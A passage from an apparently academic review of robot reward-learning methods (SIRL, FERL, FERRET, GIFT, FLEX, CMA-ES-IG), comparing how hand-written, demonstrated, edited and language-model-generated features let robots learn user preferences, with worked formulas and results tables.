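| Designing a robot's voice | Pretrained network, reduced to four numbers | 0.80 or 0.93 |
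| Handing over an object with a Jaco arm | Autoencoder, four numbers | Not measured |
| Gestures by a Blossom tabletop robot | Autoencoder, six numbers | Not measured |

The paper gives two different results for the voice task. The main text has an alignment of 0.80 for CMA-ES-IG and 0.85 for information gain, while the appendix has 0.93 and 0.94. Only the appendix figures support the researchers' claim that CMA-ES-IG was never more than 0.03 worse than the alternatives.

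In the simulations, an untrained network did about as well as a VAE or hand-made features. Each simulated person's reward was a weighted sum of the same numbers that the robot used, so by definition that person cared only about what the embedding contained. The simulations therefore show that the robot can find the weights in many kinds of space, but not whether a space contains what real people want. For example, if an autoencoder stores a fearful gesture and an excited one at the same point, a simulated person defined in that space will give both the same reward.

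The study with physical robots avoids this circularity. Fourteen people taught the Jaco arm to hand over a marker, a cup and a spoon, and the Blossom to express happiness, sadness and anger. They used each method once on each robot, without being told which it was. When they ranked the methods from 0 (worst) to 2 (best), CMA-ES-IG averaged 1.48, CMA-ES 0.89 and information gain 0.63. They also felt that the robot adapted to them more with CMA-ES-IG than with either alternative. They found CMA-ES-IG easier to use than CMA-ES, but not significantly easier than information gain (p = .22). Like CMA-ES-IG, information gain shows people behaviours that are far apart.

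These ratings are of the teaching process, and because they come from 14 students, they give only a rough idea of how other users would react. The researchers did not test whether the learned rewards predicted choices that participants had not yet made, so a robot could have felt more responsive without learning their preferences more accurately.

None of the six representations came from human similarity judgments or exploratory actions, although people who had worked on SIRL and CLEA helped develop CMA-ES-IG. This is a pity, because CMA-ES-IG uses distance in the embedding to predict which behaviours will look different to a person. An autoencoder's distances reflect differences in joint positions, while those of an encoder trained on similarity data are supposed to reflect differences that people notice. Having the same people teach Blossom once with an autoencoder and once with CLEA features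 would show whether CLEA features make ranking easier and reduce the number of rankings needed.

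## Features defined by hand, by demonstration or in words

An explicit feature, such as the distance between a mug the robot is carrying and a laptop, has a name and a definition. A designer can write it as a formula, a user can teach it by moving the robot's arm, and a language model can now write it from a typed sentence. The encoders in SIRL, RAPL and CLEA instead output unlabeled numbers. The robot's owner can't look up the one for laptop distance, because training may have spread that information over several coordinates.

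### What a written list makes easy

Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues (2022), in *Inducing Structure in Reward Learning by Learning Features*, give a typical definition of closeness to a laptop:

$$\phi_{laptop} = \max(0.3 - d,\; 0)$$

Here d is the horizontal distance in metres between the robot's hand and the laptop. The feature is 0.3 directly above the laptop, 0.1 at 20 cm, and 0 beyond 30 cm. Anyone who reads the formula can see that distances of 40 cm and 80 cm give the same value, and an owner who wants a clearance of 50 cm can get it by changing one number.

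With the features fixed, only their weights remain to learn, and a single push on the arm can adjust them. If the push turns the planned trajectory τ into τ_H, the update is

$$\theta' = \theta - \alpha\big(\Phi(\tau_H) - \Phi(\tau)\big)$$

where Φ is the sum of a feature over the trajectory, α is the step size and θ acts as a cost. Suppose the laptop feature adds up to 2.0 on the planned trip and 0.5 after the push. With α = 0.2, the cost of being near the laptop rises by 0.3. The same push may also have raised the hand a little. To avoid treating that as a wish too, Bobu and colleagues change only the weight of the feature that changed most. This rule makes little sense for an embedding, where a change in laptop distance alone can move every coordinate.

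Designers leave features out, and even the ones they think of can take a lot of trial and error to define. Users may not be able to supply the missing features because, as Bobu and colleagues argue in their work on SIRL, people can't always break down what they care about into concepts they could teach one by one.

A robot can at least detect that its list is too short. It compares the person's push, a_H, with the most efficient push that would have changed the known features by the same amount, a*_H. Its confidence that the list explains the push is

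$$\hat{\beta} \propto \frac{1}{\|a_H\|^2 - \|a_H^*\|^2}$$

Suppose the only known feature is height above the table. The owner pushes the arm sideways, away from the laptop, with a strength of 5, which also lowers the hand slightly. A downward push of strength 1 would have lowered it just as much, so the denominator in the confidence estimate is 5² − 1² = 24. If the owner had instead pushed downwards with a strength of 5 when 4.9 was enough, the denominator would be 5² − 4.9² = 0.99, and the confidence would be about 24 times as high. When confidence falls below a threshold, the robot should ask for a new feature instead of changing the weight on height.

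### Teaching a feature by moving the arm

In *Feature Expansive Reward Learning* (FERL), Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues (2020) proposed that the person teach the robot that feature by giving it feature traces. To teach closeness to the laptop, the owner puts the robot's hand directly above the laptop, where the feature is strongest, and moves it away until the distance seems safe. A few more traces start at different heights and go in different directions. The owner only has to move the arm so that the feature's value keeps falling, without ever stating that value.

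A small neural network φ then learns to give each state a number that falls along every trace. Training uses the Bradley-Terry formula with feature values in place of rewards, so P(s ≻ s′) is the probability that the feature is stronger in state s than in state s′. The loss is

$$L = -\sum_{ordered} \log P(s \succ s') \;-\; \lambda \sum_{equal} \big[\log P(s \succ s') + \log P(s' \succ s)\big]$$

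The first sum runs over all pairs in which s comes before s′ in the same trace. A trace of 31 states, the average length in the 2022 experiments, contains 465 such pairs, so ten traces contain 4,650. Neighbouring states are nearly identical, so these pairs carry much less information than 4,650 separate answers would.

The second sum is necessary because values that fall along each trace may still not be comparable between traces. The network could start one trace at 10 and another at 3, though both begin above the laptop. The second sum pairs the starts of different traces with each other, and the ends with each other, which adds 90 pairs for ten traces. If the network gives two starts the values 2 and 1, the penalty for that pair is 1.63, the sum of two terms of about 0.31 and 1.31. If it gives both the same value, the penalty falls to its minimum of 1.39. A person who can't start a trace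 where the feature is strongest can enter a percentage for how strong it is at the start.

The robot adds the new feature to its list with a weight of zero, then uses the earlier push that it couldn't explain to set the weight. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* classes traces as purely supplementary feedback because they show what a feature is but not whether the person wants more or less of it.

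### How well the traces worked

Bobu and colleagues first tested FERL with an expert who moved a physical Jaco arm. They measured each learned feature's error over 10,000 positions, many of them far from any trace. Four traces were enough for good table and laptop features. A feature penalising the space between two objects was harder to learn, and with ten traces the network learned only its general shape.

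The networks also had trouble learning from positions and orientations together because the two were correlated in the traces. So the researchers gave each network only one kind of input, such as orientation for keeping a cup upright. If a user taught a feature at home, a person or program would have to choose the input.

They compared FERL with maximum entropy inverse reinforcement learning (ME-IRL), which trains a reward network directly on demonstrations of the whole task, to see whether FERL's features led to better rewards. In each of three tasks, the robot started with two features, one irrelevant, and lacked a third. ME-IRL received the same two features, and its demonstrations were about twice as long as FERL's traces. FERL's reward was still closer to the true one at every amount of data, up to ten traces or demonstrations, and the trajectories planned with it were better. FERL kept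 improving with more data, while ME-IRL showed no such trend.

Twelve people from the campus community then taught three features each: height above the table, closeness to the laptop and closeness to a person. Eleven were men, and all had a technical background. Because of the pandemic, they used a mouse to drag a simulated arm, which several found frustrating. They practised on another feature, then gave ten traces for each of the three. Their features were much closer to the experts' than to an untrained network's. The difference between users and experts was not significant (p = .096), but a test with 12 users is too small to show that the two groups did equally well.

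How much these features helped depended on how many the robot needed. When one was missing, FERL with a novice's feature clearly beat ME-IRL (p < .0001), even though ME-IRL had expert demonstrations from the physical arm. When the robot started with no features and novices taught them all, FERL had no reliable advantage. With expert-taught features, it reliably beat ME-IRL, at least for rewards that combined two or three features. Bobu and colleagues suggest that the mouse may explain the novices' weaker result, but errors in several features can also add up in the reward. In both settings, an expert supplied the corrections or demonstrations that set the weights, so no novice taught a complete reward.

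The best evidence for FERL supports using it to repair a nearly complete list of features. Participants had some sense of how well they had taught. Those who did better than average on all three features were more certain of success before seeing the results (p = .001).

### Moving the laptop instead of the arm

A trace that moves the arm away from the laptop may also move it away from the edge of the table and change its posture. *Environment Edits as a Corrective Signal for Reward Learning* (Ngui, McBeth and Amato, 2026) describes a method in which the person can keep the robot's motion fixed and move the laptop instead. Every feature of the motion then stays the same, so only the moved object can explain the change. People can make such edits in extended reality, where they can also swap a full cup for an empty one. A virtual robot can pass over a virtual laptop without risk.

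FERL's input contains positions but not what an object is. Ngui and colleagues' system, FERRET, describes each object by its position relative to the robot's hand, its type, and attributes such as open, fragile or hot. It also includes the attributes of whatever the robot is carrying. One version, the relational model, gives every object a score g with the same network and combines the scores:

$$\phi = \text{softplus}\Big(\tau \log \sum_{o} e^{g(r_o)/\tau}\Big)$$

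r_o is the description of object o, and softplus keeps the result positive. The part in brackets is a smooth maximum. With τ = 0.5, two objects with scores of 2 and 0 give 2.01, so a harmless bowl with a score of 0 barely affects the result. Because only relative positions count, moving the laptop 10 cm left has the same effect as moving the hand 10 cm right. Two other versions use a graph network that also connects objects with each other.

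Ngui and colleagues tested three situations, with traces they made themselves and five training runs for each number of traces:

- With only the laptop to avoid, FERL and all versions of FERRET learned the feature from robot traces. From environment edits, only the relational model learned it about equally well.
- With a harmless cup beside the laptop, no model could tell from robot traces which object mattered. When the edits moved the laptop away from the cup, the relational model learned a feature close to the true one. The graph models marked too wide an area, and FERL failed.
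- In the last test, the laptop mattered only if the robot carried an open cup. FERL learned the same feature for open and closed cups, since its input didn't include the difference. The graph models came close to zero error for the closed cup.

The cup beside the laptop is the best case for edits, because the information was missing from the robot traces and a better network could not have recovered it. The open-cup feature came from unedited robot traces, half with an open cup and half "no preference" traces with a closed one. The feature should stay constant along the closed-cup traces. That test shows the value of including the right attribute, but a designer had to think of "open" beforehand, so FERRET moves part of the problem from the list of features to a list of attributes. Ngui and colleagues haven't yet run a user study.

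### Asking a language model what the person meant

A reward learned with a laptop on the table may be useless when a tablet is there instead. *GIFT* (Amin, Dennler and Bobu, 2026) addresses this by asking a language model, GPT-4o, to infer the purpose behind a demonstration. The model receives trajectories that the person prefers and others from the same scenes, such as the shortest path. Each trajectory is represented by the values of named features, and the model also receives a description of each feature. By comparing the trajectories, it might infer that the person wants to "avoid liquids near water-sensitive electronics".

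When the robot later meets new objects, the language model uses this intent to match each one to an object from training or to label it a distractor. The robot then calculates the old reward as if the scene contained the matched objects:

$$\tilde{R}(\xi') = R\big(f_{\hat{\omega}}(\xi')\big)$$

Here ξ′ is a trajectory in the new scene, ω̂ is the inferred intent, and f is the matching function. A tablet would count as a laptop, while a wooden bowl would have no effect. The reward's features and weights stay the same.

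This approach also relies on similarity, but between objects and for one purpose at a time. A paintbrush is similar to modelling clay when someone is packing art supplies, but when they are setting aside things to paint with, it is similar to watercolours and the clay is irrelevant. SIRL's encoder has to fit all such purposes with a single distance measure.

Amin and colleagues tested GIFT on carrying a mug, sweeping things away from a spill, packing a backpack and filling a drawer, with more than 50 objects divided between training and testing. They compared it with methods that matched objects by image embeddings, by text embeddings, or with the same language model but no inferred intent. They scored each method by how often it picked the preferred trajectory from a pair, using 250 pairs per scene. They report that GIFT did best on all four tasks, improving on the next best method by 7%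 on the mug and the spill and by 20% on the backpack and the drawer. Matching by image or text similarity failed in predictable ways, such as pairing a toothbrush with a paintbrush.

The simulated preferences came from known rewards. For the tests on a physical Franka arm, the researchers inferred intents from demonstrations on that arm and used them to score sets of four possible motions, each with a different object. GIFT's scores favoured the clay for the art bag and the phone for the drawer of valuables.

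Amin and colleagues also give a bound on the error, in which a match can distort the reward at most in proportion to the dissimilarity of the two states. But in GIFT, a language model judges two states to be either similar or not. If it judges them similar, their dissimilarity is zero and the bound allows no error, so the assumption behind the bound already requires the judgment to be correct. Amin and colleagues acknowledge that the model may infer an intent that is too broad or too narrow, and that GIFT cannot abstain in uncertain cases.

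### Editing the list in words

GIFT can't add a feature that the reward lacks. *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* (2026) introduces FLEX, in which the user watches the robot and types a correction such as "Don't spill coffee on my laptop!" GPT-4o then edits the feature list in three steps:

1. If no existing feature covers the complaint, it adds one, here distance from the laptop, and writes the code to compute it.
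2. It generalises features to other objects that fit the intent, so that distance from the laptop becomes distance from electronics.
3. It removes features that no longer seem relevant, such as distance from a bowl.

Demonstrations then set the weights. The researchers compared FLEX with ALGAE, which only adds features; MFE, which starts from an exhaustive list and removes items; and USF, which has the language model rewrite the list in a single step. The table gives the average reward in a grid world, scaled so that 0 is the worst possible trajectory and 1 the best.

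| Edits the situation required | FLEX | ALGAE | MFE | USF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.64 |
| Generalise | 0.91 | 0.59 | 0.70 | 0.72 |
| Remove | 1.00 | 0.95 | 1.00 | 0.90 |
| Add and generalise | 1.00 | 0.77 | 0.75 | 0.80 |
| Add and remove | 1.00 | 0.59 | 0.43 | 0.99 |
| Remove and generalise | 1.00 | 0.63 | 0.67 | 0.78 |
| All three | 0.99 | 0.69 | 0.83 | 0.78 |

Of these methods, MFE comes closest to having a designer try to list every feature, and its scores suggest that a long list doesn't help much if the robot can't work out which features to use. But the researchers built the seven situations around FLEX's three operations, which favours FLEX because it is the only method that has all three.

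They also simulated a Franka arm that received five corrections in a row, changing the objects each time. In one sequence, the arm carried coffee past a laptop and a phone. FLEX learned the true reward after one or two corrections and kept it, while the other methods got worse as irrelevant features accumulated.

Twelve people, five of them novices with robots, then typed corrections for FLEX, ALGAE and MFE. Each participant saw the robot's trajectory next to the ideal one and described the difference. The researchers had chosen the preference and used expert demonstrations to set the weights, so the study tested whether ordinary wording is good enough, much as SIRL's study tested ordinary similarity answers. Participants rated FLEX significantly higher than ALGAE on task performance, understanding their intent and avoiding unintended consequences, but significantly higher than MFE only on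 understanding their intent. They rated no method significantly easier to use.

FLEX relies on the language model's common sense, which the researchers say fails for personal or counterintuitive preferences. For example, a model can infer that coffee is bad for a phone, but not which mug is the owner's favourite. FLEX also ignores what a sentence implies about weights, so "stay even further away from the laptop" has no direct effect if laptop distance is already a feature.

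### Can these methods be ranked against SIRL?

No published experiment appears to directly compare an encoder trained on similarity judgments with features that someone wrote, taught or described in words. SIRL's baselines were self-supervised, preference-trained or untrained encoders. GIFT and FLEX cite SIRL, but neither lists a similarity-trained encoder as a baseline.

It is tempting to compare the results anyway. A FERL user taught the table and laptop features with 20 traces, while SIRL's ten participants gave 1,000 answers about the same two features. But a trace takes longer than a click, and it also tells the robot that the whole movement is about one particular feature. The robots received different inputs too:

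| Method | What people supplied | What the robot received | Main measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| SIRL | Similarity answers | Raw positions and rotations over a whole trajectory | Share of preference pairs predicted |
| FERL | Traces, then corrections or demonstrations | Positions or orientation in one state | Error over many states |
| FERRET | Traces and edits by the researchers | Positions, object types and attributes | Error over many states |
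| GIFT | Demonstrations | Named objects and features | Share of pairs ranked correctly with new objects |
| FLEX | Typed corrections and demonstrations | Named objects and features | Reward of the planned trajectory |

Different measures can rank the same two learned rewards in opposite orders. Suppose four trajectories have true rewards of 10, 2, 1 and 0. One learned reward ranks them 2, 10, 1, 0, which gets five of the six pairs right, but a robot that follows it picks the trajectory worth 2. Another ranks them 10, 0, 1, 2, which gets only three pairs right, but the robot picks the best trajectory. The first learned reward scores higher on SIRL's measure, and the second scores higher on FLEX's.

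A shared baseline would help, but "random" means different things in SIRL and FERL. FERL's error compares a trained network's output with an untrained network's. SIRL's feature prediction error allows a regression first, so even an untrained encoder could recover some features.

### When something new appears on the table

We can compare the methods by the work each leaves to the owner. Suppose the robot already keeps a mug away from a laptop. One day there is also a tablet on the table, and later the owner starts to mind how far the mug tilts.

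| Method | A tablet appears | The owner starts to mind tilt |
|---|---|---|
| Written list | The designer extends the laptop feature to tablets | The designer writes a tilt feature, and the owner's corrections set its weight |
| FERL | The owner gives several traces away from the tablet | The owner gives several traces from tilted to upright, then a correction |
| FERRET | The owner moves the tablet in the scene, once its type is in the input | The owner gives robot traces, since tilt is part of the motion |
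| GIFT | The owner does nothing if the inferred intent covers tablets | The designer adds a tilt feature if there is none, and the owner gives new demonstrations |
| FLEX | The owner does nothing if the feature already covers electronics, or types a sentence | The owner types a sentence and gives demonstrations |
| SIRL | People answer similarity queries about scenes with a tablet | The owner answers preference queries, or new similarity queries if the encoder has dropped tilt |

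With named features, the repair is to add a tilt feature, which leaves the laptop feature unchanged. But retraining SIRL's encoder can change every embedding, so every reward head must be refitted, even for owners who never cared about tilt. They needn't answer their preference queries again if the robot has stored their answers, but someone should check that the new encoder still captures what the old one did.

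The language-based methods require the least work from the owner, but they can apply a feature to objects the owner didn't want it to cover. If the tablet is waterproof and the owner wants the mug right next to it, FLEX may keep the mug away because tablets are electronics. The owner can at least read the feature's name and type a correction. With SIRL, the owner would express this preference by choosing between trips, which works only if the encoder distinguishes the tablet from the laptop.

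Similarity queries could help more when the owner can't name the problem. Someone may dislike the way the arm swings a mug past their face without knowing whether the speed, the height or the angle bothers them. Bobu and colleagues acknowledge that a person might not know how to demonstrate an abstract idea like comfort, and the word "comfort" alone doesn't specify what a language model should measure. The owner could still say which two of three movements felt alike. It is unknown whether such answers would teach the robot the right feature, because the experimenters in both the SIRL and FERL studies told participants which features to think about.
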